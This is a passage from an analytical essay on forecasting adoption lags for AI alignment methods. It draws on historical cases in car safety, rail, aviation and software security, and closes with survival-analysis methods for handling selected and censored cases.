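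Bommasani and colleagues conclude that it took decades for a new idea to become commonly accepted. That seems to combine two lags. The 1968 rule required car makers to install seat belts, while the poll 16 years later presumably concerned laws that required people to wear them. If an alignment method is part of a model's training, users don't have to do anything to adopt it, so the nine years from 1959 to 1968 are the closer comparison.

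They also had a different purpose, which was to argue that safety rules need not harm an industry. Belts save lives without making cars worse at carrying people, and the laws did not make American cars unaffordable. The example appears in a group of "positive outcomes", and cases picked for their good results are a poor sample for estimating lags. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, notes that some uses of history need only a minimal resemblance between the cases, such as citing early proposals for international control of atomic energy as a precedent for ambitious AI proposals. Estimating an adoption lag in years requires a much closer match.

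Bommasani and colleagues concede three differences between seat belts and AI. The most obvious is that AI changes many times faster than cars did, so society has a fraction of the time to settle on rules. This is a reason to want a shorter lag, but it doesn't show that the lag will be shorter. In the condition R + L < D, the faster pace reduces D and leaves L unchanged.

The other two differences point toward a longer lag for AI. First, a government can enforce a seat belt rule within its borders, but computing technologies cross borders, so a mandate in one country could miss some of the developers that matter. Second, drivers can reduce their own risk by wearing a belt, but nobody can opt out of the effects that widely used AI has on society. Buyers who can't protect themselves by choosing a safer model have less reason to pay for one.

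### Scoring the cases

The table scores these cases against a hypothetical training method that developers apply only to new models and that makes the models no better at paid work. A case gets one point for each answer that matches the AI column, and half a point where only one of the two answers is "partly". The answers are judgments, and another rater could reasonably disagree with several of them.

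| Question | New training method | Air brake, passenger | Air brake, freight | Seat belts in new cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company decide for its users? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Would failures mainly hurt its customers? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does the measure also improve the product? | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Must it go onto units already in service? | No | Yes | Yes | No |
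| Must several companies act together? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders easily see failures? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can one government compel most adopters? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score out of 7 | – | 2.5 | 3 | 4 |

With lags of 8, 13 and 9 years, the weighted average is

(2.5 × 8 + 3 × 13 + 4 × 9) ÷ 9.5 = 10 years

The unweighted average is also 10 years, so the weights make no difference here. The start date affects the result substantially: measuring the freight lag from the 1869 patent makes it 31 years and raises the weighted average to 15.7. Three American cases are too few for a real forecast, and their lags end at different points: a nearly complete switch, a legal deadline, and a rule for new cars only.

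The two air brake columns have almost the same total, although the two branches of the industry adopted the brake at very different speeds. The scoring misses this difference because it counts every question equally, while Usselman considers coordination especially important. A forecaster who agrees with Usselman could drop any case that differs from the target on coordination, which leaves passenger brakes and seat belts and gives an estimate of 8.6 years. The forecaster has to make that choice before calculating the estimate, to avoid picking cases that give a preferred answer.

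The result also depends on the alignment method. If the method is a test that works only when developers agree on a common standard, the answer about acting together becomes "yes", and freight brakes become the closest case with 4 points. Under Green and Armstrong's rule of using only the closest case, the forecast then rises from 9 years to 13. Software cases such as browser encryption might match AI better than any of these three, since they don't require fitting new equipment the way freight brakes did, on a million cars.

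## Recorded lags in transport and industry

The air brake and the seat belt each have only a few dates a forecaster can use. The record for cars since the 1980s is much fuller, because owners must register them and insurers track each model's equipment. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a non-profit funded by American car insurers, combines these data. In *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2012), HLDI estimated, for each of six safety features, how many vehicles on US roads had it and when 95% would have that feature. It has updated the forecast almost every year since, so the record also shows how accurate adoption forecasts have been.

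### How the car forecasts work

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) lists whether each feature is standard, optional or missing for every model year, make and model line. It counts a feature as "available" if it is standard or optional, then matches the list to counts of registered vehicles. In 2007, for example, electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, was standard on 7.1% of registered vehicles and optional on another 9.2%, so it was available on 16.3%.

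A forecast also requires an estimate of the future fleet. In 2012 HLDI assumed that Americans would register 10 million new vehicles a year and would scrap cars of each age at the same average rate as in the past. About 13.57 million cars of model year 2008 were on the road in 2010. The number of cars of that age had typically fallen by 1.46% over the next year, so HLDI projected about 13.37 million for 2011. It repeated this step for every model year up to 2050.

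The last ingredient is the share of each model year's cars that have the feature. HLDI fitted a probit model to the past data:

share with the feature = Φ(a + b × calendar year + c × model year)

Here Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and HLDI estimated a, b and c from the data. If a federal rule required the feature, HLDI set the share to 100% from the model year the requirement took effect. To get the forecast for the whole fleet, HLDI multiplied each model year's share by the number of its cars still registered and added up the results.

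The curve approaches 100% but never reaches it. Real fleets may never reach it either, because some owners keep old cars as collectables. HLDI uses 95% as its main threshold.

| Feature | Continuously on sale since model year | Available on, in 2010 | Forecast year for 95% | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver front airbag | 1984 | 88% | 2016 | 32 |
| Antilock brakes | 1985 | 88% | 2015 | 30 |
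| Side airbag | 1995 | 49% | 2026 | 31 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 27% | 2029 | 34 |
| Head-protecting side airbag | 1998 | 41% | 2028 | 30 |
| Forward collision warning | 2000 | 1% | 2049 or 2050 | about 50 |

Five of the six lags fall between 30 and 34 years, but this agreement is weaker evidence for a typical value than it appears. None of the features had reached 95% by 2010, so each lag is partly a forecast, and all six forecasts use the same assumptions about scrapping. The collision-warning figure is based on very little data, since the feature was available on only about 1% of vehicles. The starting dates also leave out false starts. Chrysler offered antilock brakes on its 1971 Imperial, and General Motors put front airbags in a limited number of cars in the mid-1970s. Counting from 1971 would make the lag for antilock brakes 44 years instead of 30.

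### Decision time and replacement time

A 30-year lag contains two different delays: the time before makers or operators decide, or are required, to use a technology (decision time), and the time it takes for old units without it to wear out (replacement time).

HLDI estimated how long replacing older cars would delay the spread of forward collision warning by asking what would happen if every new car had it from model year 2013. The feature would still not reach 95% of the fleet until 2034, 21 years later, because so many older cars would remain on the road. On the path carmakers were following, HLDI expected it to reach 95% in 2050, so its gradual introduction in new cars would add another 16 years.

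Replacement takes so long because annual sales are small relative to the fleet. *New safety tech takes decades to hit entire car market* (2012), a Cars.com article, makes a rough estimate of 24 years by dividing a fleet of 240 million vehicles by 10 million new ones a year. This assumes that the oldest cars leave first. If owners scrapped cars at random, replacing 95% of the fleet would take about 70 years at the same rate of sales. HLDI's estimate is close to the shorter figure because old cars leave the road much faster than new ones, but a modest number of long-lived cars can considerably delay the last few percent.

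The bulletins also contain enough data to estimate decision time for features now on nearly all new models. In the table below, the airbag forecasts are from 2012 and the other two are from HLDI's 2024 update.

| Feature | First model year | Standard on nearly all new models | Decision time | Further years to 95% of vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver front airbag | 1984 | 2001 | 17 years | 15 |
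| Side airbag | 1995 | 2010 | 15 years | 16 |
| Head-protecting side airbag | 1998 | 2010 | 12 years | 18 |
| Electronic stability control | 1995 | 2012 | 17 years | 22 |
| Rear camera | 2002 | 2019 | 17 years | 21 |

"Nearly all" here means 88% of model lines for head-protecting airbags, 92% for side airbags, and at least 98% for front airbags and rear cameras. For stability control, 2012 is the first full model year after a federal rule took effect in September 2011. HLDI counts each model line once, however many cars it sells, and new features usually appear first on luxury cars that sell in small numbers.

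Decision time is more relevant than the full 30 years for an alignment method that a developer builds into each new model. Using the full 30 years would roughly double the estimate. The decisions alone still took 12 to 17 years in an industry with a strong regulator and well-publicized accidents.

These decision times start at first use, but the lag L starts when the technology is proven to work, which tends to be later for car features. In 2009, HLDI published the first study of how a collision-avoidance system affected insurance losses. In June 2011, it found that Volvo's City Safety, which brakes automatically at low speed, cut claims for damage to other people's property by 27% compared with similar cars. Automatic emergency braking was standard on 43% of new model lines in 2019 and 67% in 2021. If the 2011 study counts as proof, carmakers took about nine years to make the feature standard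 on half of their new model lines.

### How the forecasts moved

HLDI's later bulletins offer a rare chance to check a long-range adoption forecast against data. The main revisions are in its 2015, 2017, 2020, 2022, 2023 and 2024 updates.

| Bulletin | Stability control reaches 95% | Front crash prevention reaches 95% | Assumed yearly slowdown in scrappage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2029 | 2049 or 2050 (available) | none |
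| 2015 | 2032 | 2045 (available) | 0.2% |
| 2017 | not included | 2043 (equipped) | 0.2% |
| 2020 | 2033, or 2035 after a recession | 2043 or 2044 (equipped) | 0.21% |
| 2022 | 2035 | 2044 (equipped) | 0.12% |
| 2023 | 2035 | 2045 (equipped) | 0.22% |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2044 (equipped) | 0.19% |

The stability-control forecast is the more instructive of the two. By 2012 the law required the feature on nearly every new car, so HLDI only had to predict how fast Americans would replace their old cars. It had decades of registration data, and the date still slipped by five years.

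Slower scrapping is one reason. In 2012 HLDI assumed that cars would be scrapped at the same rates as before, although those rates had been falling for 30 years. From 2015 it included this decline in its forecasts. In the 2024 version, each model year's scrappage rate is 0.19% lower than the previous model year's. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, puts the average age of an American passenger vehicle at 12.8 years, up 10.3% in a decade.

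This may not explain the whole five-year slip. HLDI tested different scrappage rates and found that small changes had little effect. New-car sales matter too, and registrations of new vehicles fell by 22% in 2020. Before the full effects of the pandemic were clear, HLDI modelled a recession like the one of 2007 to 2009 and found that it would delay stability control by two years. HLDI doesn't divide the slip among these causes.

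The forecast dates for front crash prevention seem to have moved five or six years earlier, but the definitions changed. The 2012 forecast covered collision warning and counted cars on which it was available, even if the buyer didn't order it. Since 2017 HLDI has estimated how many cars are actually equipped, using data from about a dozen manufacturers, and has allowed for an industry commitment on automatic braking. According to the 2024 bulletin, counting only equipped cars makes the date at which a feature reaches half the fleet one to five years later. The improvement would therefore probably look larger under the old definition.

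Forecasts of carmakers' decisions erred in the other direction. In 2017 HLDI expected automatic emergency braking to be on about 5% of registered vehicles in 2021. In 2022 it put the 2021 figure at 18%. Yet in both bulletins HLDI expected the share to reach 95% in 2045. Manufacturers had added the feature much faster than expected, but millions of people were still driving cars they had bought before it became common.

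The National Safety Council also reports a May 2025 update, in which HLDI expects 59% of vehicles to have front crash prevention and 55% to have automatic emergency braking in 2029. These figures are broadly in line with the 2024 forecasts of 55% and 51% for 2028.

A safety feature may be switched off even in cars that have it. Moore (2025) reported in *ADAS and Automated Driving* that, among cars checked at dealerships, front crash prevention was switched on in 93% in both 2018 and 2024, while lane departure mitigation was on in 51% in 2018 and 87% in 2024. A forecaster who counted installed equipment as adoption would have overstated the use of lane departure mitigation in 2018 by almost a factor of two.

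### What moved carmakers

The history of car safety features gives mixed evidence on how much a legal requirement shortens decision time. Side airbags and stability control both reached the US market in model year 1995. Of the two, federal rules required only stability control. By 2010, just before that rule took effect, carmakers had made both standard on more than 90% of model lines.

The regulator required stability control but not side airbags. According to Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, side airbags took 10 years to become available on 25% of registered vehicles, compared with 16 years for stability control. The comparison shows that carmakers can make a feature nearly universal without a rule. It doesn't show that the rule was useless, because carmakers may have fitted stability control quickly in the last few years of its adoption because they expected the rule. Antilock brakes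 were standard on 99% of model lines by 2010, even though early research found no safety benefit and the regulator never required them.

The benefit of a mandate also depends on when it comes. In 2012, HLDI forecast that fitting collision warning to every car from model year 2013 would bring the 95% date forward by 16 years. In 2015, it estimated that a mandate for 2016 models would bring it forward by only six years, from 2045 to 2039, and that replacing older cars would still take 23 years. The benefit had shrunk because carmakers were already adding the technology, going from offering collision warning on 12% of model lines to offering front crash prevention on 42%.

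Automatic emergency braking spread through a voluntary agreement. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised to make it standard on nearly all their light vehicles by the production year that began in September 2022. It was standard on 7% of model lines in 2016 and on 78% in 2023. Automotive Fleet's *Automakers Fulfill Autobrake Pledge for Light-Duty Vehicles* reports that all 20 kept the promise. Any carmaker that broke it would have been easy to identify, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which helped broker the agreement, reported on who had met it.

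The promise required little, however. A system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A federal rule issued in 2024 is much stricter. According to IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance*, systems must brake automatically for vehicles ahead at speeds up to 90 mph and for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph, in daylight and in the dark. Carmakers have until September 2029 to comply, and the regulator wants to extend the deadline to 2031. Counting from first use in model year 2006, the weak version has a decision time of about 17 years, and the strong version will take at least 23. An alignment method could also have two separate lags if developers adopt a less demanding version of it first.

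Safety ratings seem to have had a strong effect too. In IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019), HLDI compared how quickly cars improved on two frontal crash tests. After IIHS introduced the first in 1995, the share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by 2 percentage points a year. For a harder test that began in 2012, the share rose by 6 points a year. Matt Moore of HLDI attributed the faster improvement to carmakers' use of ratings in their marketing. That is plausible, but carmakers in 2012 also had better design tools and 17 years of practice at passing crash tests.

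Curve-adaptive headlights, which turn with the steering wheel, show how adoption can stall. They went on sale in 2004, and only about 7% of vehicles had them by 2023. Although they lower insurance claims, the share of model lines with them as standard fell between 2015 and 2020. HLDI suggests this is partly because cars could earn the top headlight rating with ordinary LED headlights. In 2015 HLDI expected curve-adaptive headlights to reach 95% of vehicles in 2045, but it now expects this to happen after 2050, if at all.

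### Studies of many industries

Economists have measured adoption lags across a wider range of technologies, mostly ones that companies bought to make money. Edwin Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961), an early and influential study, followed 12 innovations through large American firms in coal mining, iron and steel, brewing and railways. After the first firm introduced an innovation, it took an average of 7.8 years for half of the firms to do so, with a range of 0.9 to 15 years.

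Mansfield counted firms rather than machines, so a railway became an adopter when it first used a new device, even if most of its equipment was still old. The average of 7.8 years is therefore mostly decision time, and it is close to the nine years that automatic braking took to become standard on half of new model lines. Mansfield also found that innovations spread faster the more profitable they were and the less investment they required. An alignment method may cost little to install, but if it brings in no revenue, Mansfield's results suggest a longer lag than for an equally cheap innovation that pays for itself.

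*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

The 45-year average is a poor starting point for forecasting how fast AI companies will adopt alignment methods. It measures how long technologies took to reach a country, and the sample includes many poor countries far from where the inventors worked. Frontier developers are few, rich and well informed about each other's research. The trend toward shorter lags is more relevant, although it concerns technologies in general and may not hold for safety measures that companies would rather not pay for.

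### Two fast cases

Some safety technologies have spread in a year or two. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Later that month, the Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to put ground proximity warning systems in their large jet and turboprop aircraft by December 1975. The system measures height above the ground by radio and sounds an alarm when the ground is getting close too quickly. Engineers had developed it in the late 1960s, so the total lag was roughly seven years, but the regulator gave airlines only about a year to install it.

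Medicine packaging changed even faster. In autumn 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol capsules that someone had laced with cyanide. On November 5, the Food and Drug Administration published a rule requiring tamper-resistant packaging for most nonprescription medicines. Manufacturers had to phase it in from February 1983, and shops could not sell old stock after early February 1984. Less than 17 months passed between the deaths and the final deadline.

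Replacement was quick in both cases. Airlines could install the warning system in aircraft they already owned. Shops sell a bottle of painkillers within months, so old packaging soon disappears. AI developers can also replace old models quickly in their own services by retiring them on a date they choose.

### Explaining the spread

Replacement time accounts for much of the difference between the fastest and slowest cases, since owners rarely add safety equipment to old cars.

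Decision times are harder to explain. Both fast cases involved shocking deaths, a government order within weeks, and a remedy that was cheap and ready. But a disaster does not always make adoption quick. The law requiring positive train control also came within weeks of a deadly collision, and the railways still needed 12 years to comply. Their system had to work across many companies' trains and tracks, whereas an airline could fit a warning device to one aircraft without consulting anyone. The slow spread of air brakes on freight trains also suggests that adoption takes longer when companies have to coordinate.

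A government order doesn't seem necessary either, given the side airbag and the automatic braking agreement. Outsiders could test both features, and carmakers could advertise the results. Curve-adaptive headlights lost that advantage once cheaper lights could earn the same top rating. These cases suggest that a respected public test could shorten the lag for an alignment method, provided developers can't pass it more cheaply another way.

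The evidence for these explanations is weak. This section covers about a dozen cases and at least five possible causes: cost, readiness, coordination, public pressure and legal force. Several causes changed together in most cases, so comparing cases can't separate their effects. The two fast cases are also famous partly because they were fast. A forecaster who collected only well-known disasters would miss those that led to regulatory hearings but no change. To estimate how often a disaster leads to quick adoption, a researcher would have to list every serious accident in an industry, the remedy investigators recommended for each, and how long that remedy took to come into use, if it ever did.

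## Recorded lags in software security

Most software security protections have taken far longer to spread than the year or two they would need if replacing old software were the only obstacle. Software has almost none of the replacement time that delays safety features in cars. A company can send an update to a billion devices within weeks, and a few companies make the browsers and operating systems that most people use.

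### Free certificates and the encrypted web

HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website so that nobody in between can read or change the page. Netscape put the underlying protocol into its own browser in the mid-1990s, so a major vendor was using it almost at once. Twenty years later, most page loads were still unencrypted. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) puts the encrypted share in Google's Chrome browser at about 30–45% in 2015.

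The browsers were ready, but each website operator still had to obtain a certificate, a file in which a trusted organization vouches that an encryption key belongs to the site. In 2015 the five largest issuers charged an average of $178 a year for a single-domain certificate, according to FOSSlife's *Open Source Success*, and installing it was complicated. Aas et al. (2019) describe how they designed Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, to remove the fee and automate installation.

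Let's Encrypt issued its first certificate on September 14, 2015. ISRG (2025), which runs it, reports that the encrypted share of Firefox users' connections rose from below 30% worldwide to around 80% in about five years. In Chrome the share reached 95–99% by around 2020. The starting level is uncertain, because *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025) gives 39% of page loads. On any of these figures, HTTPS passed the halfway mark between 2015 and 2020, 20 to 25 years after the protocol appeared.

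Free certificates were probably only part of the cause, and Aas doesn't give them all the credit. Hosting companies such as Squarespace and Shopify built Let's Encrypt into their services, and Chrome showed a "Not Secure" warning on unencrypted pages.

Progress has been slow since 2020. Chrome's team contacted the companies responsible for the most unencrypted traffic and found that for many of them, switching wasn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Since 2022, users had been able to opt in to a warning before opening an unencrypted site. In October 2025, the team therefore announced that a year later Chrome would turn this warning on by default for everyone on public sites.

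### Control-flow integrity

Attackers often take over a program by corrupting its memory so that it jumps to instructions of their choice. Control-flow integrity (CFI) checks the destination before such a jump and stops the program if it isn't legitimate. *Twenty years later* (Houy and Bartel, 2024) dates the idea to a 2005 paper. For almost a decade no version was fit for general use, and most early attempts slowed programs down too much. In 2014 researchers added CFI to two widely used compilers. Microsoft first released its own version for Windows that November, according to *SoK* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024), and Google began using CFI in Android in 2018.

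Microsoft adopted the method nine years after the paper and Google 13 years after, but much of that time was research. If the lag starts when a method demonstrably works, 2014 is the better starting date, which makes the lag less than a year for Microsoft and four years for Google.

CFI has since spread much further in Windows than in Linux. Becker and colleagues found only 2.63% of program files unprotected in a preview build of Windows 11. In Linux, each program's developers largely decide whether to turn CFI on. Houy and Bartel found it in 0.22% of the relevant files in Debian and 0.08% in Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux. According to *Paper Notes* (2025), a critical review of their work, their detection tool recognizes only one compiler's CFI on one family of processors. The true Linux figures may therefore be higher.

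The two surveys seem to conflict on Android, probably because the teams counted different things. Houy and Bartel report that the protected share of files rose from about 2.7% to 28.7% by 2022. Becker and colleagues report less than 17% on most recent phones, with no progress over time. On Google's Pixel 7, Becker and colleagues found CFI in 7% of 234 programs, 17% of 998 shared libraries and all 241 kernel modules, which are add-on parts of the system's core. Together, that is 426 protected files out of 1,473, or 29%, almost exactly Houy and Bartel's figure. Google seems to have protected the core thoroughly but left most other files unprotected.

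Houy and Bartel suggest several reasons for the low coverage. Building a program with CFI takes much more memory and computing time. The checks can also crash programs that call functions in unexpected ways, unless someone finds those functions and exempts them. The need to coordinate with other companies doesn't explain the low coverage, because Google controls everything on a Pixel. The Xiaomi 13, another Android phone, had CFI in 65% of its libraries, so much higher coverage was possible.

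Partial coverage may protect users less than the percentages suggest. In the survey by Becker and colleagues, every protected Android program relied on at least one unprotected library, which gives an attacker a way around the checks. Coverage on Windows is nearly complete, but Microsoft's original version of the protection lets a program jump to any function on a general list. A stricter version that also checks the function's type was available only in preview builds. Carmakers similarly met their promise on automatic braking with a fairly undemanding version.

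### How much slowdown companies accept

Security researchers often explain slow uptake by performance overhead, the extra time or memory that a protection uses. *GPT Conjecture* (2019), a paper about control-flow integrity (CFI), not language models, gives a common rule of thumb. Industry generally adopts defences that slow programs by less than 5% on average, and those that slow them by more than 10% rarely spread. One of its examples of a successful defence with low overhead is address space layout randomization, which loads parts of a program at unpredictable places in memory so that attackers can't easily find them.

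Companies appear to accept larger increases in memory use than in running time. Site isolation keeps each website in a separate process, which makes it harder for a malicious page to read another site's data. It uses 10–13% more memory, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018), but Chrome turns it on by default on desktop computers.

*Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (2022) tested five standard protections that makers of embedded devices, such as routers, often leave out. On a small Raspberry Pi computer, the five together slowed programs by 10.9% and made the files 17.3% larger. The slowdown is just above the 10% limit, so it could explain why manufacturers leave the protections out. But the researchers did not ask the manufacturers, and they also blame old build tools and the reuse of old program files.

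None of this work measures how much faster a protection would spread if it had lower overhead. Houy and Bartel come closest by comparing two kinds of CFI in Android. The kind that protects returns from functions is simpler and has lower overhead. It arrived a year later than the other but was in 31.6% of files by 2022, slightly ahead. The comparison is weak evidence that lower overhead speeds adoption, because the gap is small and Becker and colleagues found this kind in almost no ordinary programs or libraries.

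### Post-quantum encryption

A large enough quantum computer could break the method that browsers and websites now use to agree on a secret key. Post-quantum encryption relies on mathematical problems that such a machine should be unable to solve. It is useful before the machine exists, because attackers can record traffic today and decrypt it later.

Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that the company, whose network carries traffic for many websites, tested two versions of post-quantum encryption with Google in 2018. One was fast but broke a small share of connections. Its keys made the browser's opening message too long for a single network packet, and some network equipment only worked if the message fit in one. Cloudflare estimates that without this problem, Chrome would have rolled out post-quantum encryption five years earlier.

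Google's staff spent part of those years persuading equipment vendors to fix their products. Cloudflare turned on post-quantum encryption for nearly all its customers in October 2022, and Chrome turned it on for desktop users in March 2024. Post-quantum encryption protected most human traffic to Cloudflare by late October 2025 and more than two-thirds of browser traffic by June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026). The lag from the 2018 test was four years to first default use and seven to majority use. Measured from 1996, when cryptographers proposed the underlying mathematics, the lags were 26 and 29 years.

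Uptake of post-quantum encryption in late 2025 depended on how many people had to act. A few browser makers had brought it to half of Cloudflare's human traffic. Among the 100,000 most popular domains, where large hosting companies make many of the decisions, 39% supported it. Only 3.7% of the servers that customers run behind Cloudflare's network did. Cloudflare has since made the choice automatic on those connections, according to its *Automatic Key Exchange*. Even within Cloudflare, some engineering teams had not finished upgrading their internal connections two years after the company asked them all to do so in 2023.

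Most of this traffic had already moved to post-quantum encryption when President Trump ordered federal agencies on June 22, 2026 to convert their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030. Earlier government targets, some from 2022, may have encouraged vendors, but browser makers adopted the encryption years before any of those deadlines.

The order also requires post-quantum authentication, which proves that a website is genuine, by the end of 2031. In June 2026 this existed only in early pilots. The new signatures are larger, and browsers, servers and certificate issuers all have to upgrade. Cloudflare complains that the order doesn't define "transition". A server could support the new method, prefer it, or refuse to use the old one, but only refusing the old method fully prevents an attacker from forcing a connection back to it.

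### Signed domain names

The domain name system translates a name such as example.com into the address of a server. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures that let computers detect forged answers. After 20 years, only 7% of domains have a complete set of signatures, according to APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), and 36% of users' lookups go through a server that checks them. CircleID notes that domain owners choose whether to sign. Checking depends largely on internet providers, who each choose for many customers at once.

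Signing a domain takes several manual steps, often at more than one company. A mistake can make the site unreachable for users whose provider checks signatures, and the outage can last until stored copies of the faulty record expire. The owner therefore risks an immediate outage to guard against an attack that may never happen.

Software that automates the work already works well for several national domains, including those of Switzerland and Sweden. The operator of .com, which has 42% of the world's domains, can't use it without approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. Engineers have published guidelines meant to help win that approval.

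In 2023, about 60% of .nl domain names were signed with DNSSEC, compared with 4.3% of .com names. APNIC attributes the Dutch figure to incentives that included payments. The protection was the same for both, but the two registries may differ in other ways that affect adoption.

### The lags compared

The table measures each lag from the publication of the design where possible. For post-quantum encryption, it starts from the 2018 test because the version now in use is much newer than the mathematics behind it.

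| Protection | Start | Years to first major vendor | Years to majority use | What ended the wait, or prolongs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web connections | Mid-1990s | About 0 | 20 to 25 | Free, automated certificates |
| CFI in Windows | 2005 | 9 | 19 at most | A practical version that Microsoft built in |
| CFI in Android | 2005 | 13 | Not reached after 18 | Crashes and extra work for developers |
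| Post-quantum encryption | 2018 | 4 | 7 | Repairs to network equipment, then defaults |
| Checking signed domain names | About 2005 | 10 at most | Not reached after 20 | Unclear benefit to internet providers |
| Signing domain names | About 2005 | – | Not reached after 20 | Manual setup and risk of outages |

Every entry in the last column is a judgment, since several things usually changed together. "Majority use" is also measured in different units: page loads, program files, traffic, lookups and domains.

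### Decision time when updates are nearly free

Replacement time is close to zero, so the remaining lag is mostly decision time, plus the work of making a protection compatible with everything around it. Once a practical version existed, Netscape and Microsoft used it within about a year, while Google took four years with CFI and Cloudflare took four with post-quantum encryption. Only the first two would have met the deadline of the funder in the earlier example, who needed developers to adopt a method within 24 months.

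A frontier developer decides for all its users, as Microsoft did, so the 20-year lags for encrypted connections and signed domain names are poor guides to how quickly a new training procedure will be adopted. They are better guides for a safety tool that thousands of business customers would each have to set up. These cases suggest that the developer should turn such a tool on by default.

Central control doesn't guarantee thorough adoption. Google could have put CFI in far more of Android, but enabling it in each additional program risked new crashes and took an engineer's time. An alignment method might spread slowly for the same reasons if it makes a model worse at some tasks and the developer has to track down each problem. The developer could then use the method in one model quickly but leave it out of its other models for years.

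Software that is easy to update also makes it easy to stop using a protection. Some internet providers have checked domain signatures for more than a decade, but others, including Altibox in Norway and Telkom in South Africa, have been turning the checks off (APNIC, 2025). Unlike a carmaker, which can't remotely remove the airbags from cars it has already sold, an AI developer can drop an alignment method from its next model. Forecasters who predict when a developer will first use a method should therefore also predict whether it will stay in use, for example whether the developer's best model a year later will still use it.

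## Estimating a distribution from selected and unfinished cases

A forecaster can turn past lags into probabilities by counting. Suppose AI developers adopted four alignment methods 1, 2, 4 and 7 years after researchers showed each one worked. Two of the four took two years or less, so the forecaster would give a similar method a 50% chance of being adopted within two years.

These lags average 3.5 years, but the funder can't tell from the average how likely the method is to meet the deadline. One slow case can also raise the average a lot. If the slowest method had taken 27 years instead of 7, the average would be 8.5 years. The median would still be 3 years (halfway between 2 and 4), and the chance of adoption within 24 months would still be 50%.

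Counting works only if the list fairly represents what happens to new methods, and lists of past technologies usually don't.

### What goes wrong with the list

Histories tend to leave out inventions that nobody adopted. Because of this survivorship bias, the lags they record are typical only of successes. Among consumer products, for example, failures are common. *Making the best use of management judgment in new product forecasting* (Goodwin, 2016) gives failure rates of 70–80% for new US grocery products and 35–41% in another study. The failure rate for alignment methods is unknown, and it can't be estimated from a list of successes.

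A list of adopted methods also leaves out recent ones that have not been adopted yet. A method invented three years ago can appear on the list only if its lag was under three years. Statisticians call the methods still waiting censored, meaning that the forecaster knows only a minimum for their lags. Dropping censored cases makes lags look too short, especially in a young field where most methods are recent.

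Using only old cases isn't a good solution either. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) describes the same trade-off for companies that forecast sales. Recent products reflect current conditions but have short sales histories, while older products have long histories from a market that may have changed.

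Famous slow cases, by contrast, make the estimated lag too long. Suppose that 80 of 100 technologies took 5 years to spread and 20 took 30 years, for an average of 10 years. If historians wrote about all the slow ones but only a quarter of the fast ones, a forecaster would find 20 of each and calculate an average of 17.5 years.

Choosing cases at random avoids this problem. In *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, Huitema (2021) drew 20 of the 209 documents published that year in the main series of internet specifications and examined how widely each was used. Huitema rated three as highly deployed, six as medium, and six as having some use or a single implementation. Use was unknown for four, and the question didn't apply to the last, an opinion piece. One of the three highly deployed specifications had 418 academic citations, but another had only one, and a researcher looking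 for well-known documents could easily have missed that second specification.

Huitema concedes that even this sample has survivorship bias, because many drafts never become published documents, and suggests checking what happened to 20 abandoned drafts chosen at random. For alignment, a forecaster could sample from all the methods presented at one year's main conferences, whether or not they were later adopted.

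Cases from one industry also provide less information than their number suggests. The six car features that HLDI studied all spread through the same fleet, for example, so when owners keep their cars longer, every feature takes longer to spread. If ρ is the correlation between any two lags in an industry, then n cases are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With six features and a correlation of 0.5, that is only 1.7. A forecaster would therefore learn more from one railway case than from a seventh car feature.

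Adding the medians of separate stages can misstate the median of the whole lag by much more than in the AIDS trials mentioned earlier. Suppose three technologies had decision times of 1, 2 and 9 years and replacement times of 8, 1 and 2 years, in the same order. Both medians are 2 years, so adding them gives 4, but the actual totals are 9, 3 and 11 years, with a median of 9. Averages can be added if they come from the same cases, but medicine's 17-year figure combined averages from different studies.

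### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Censored cases still contain information, since a method that developers have ignored for eight years is evidence that lags can be long. Medical researchers also have censored cases when a study ends with some patients still alive. They commonly use the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which counts each patient for as long as researchers know the patient survived, as *Survival Analysis Part I* explains.

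Suppose the forecaster finds four more methods that developers were still not using 3, 5, 8 and 10 years after researchers showed that they worked. The full list now has eight methods:

- Adopted after 1, 2, 4 and 7 years
- Still unused after 3, 5, 8 and 10 years

At each adoption, the forecaster counts the methods that were still unused and under observation just before it, and calculates the share of them that remained unused. Multiplying these shares together gives the estimated share of all methods still unadopted at that time. If n is the number of methods still waiting just before an adoption, and d is the number that developers adopt at that moment, then

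new share unadopted = old share unadopted × (1 − d ÷ n)

| Years since proof | Methods still waiting (n) | Adopted (d) | Share of those that remain unused | Estimated share unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

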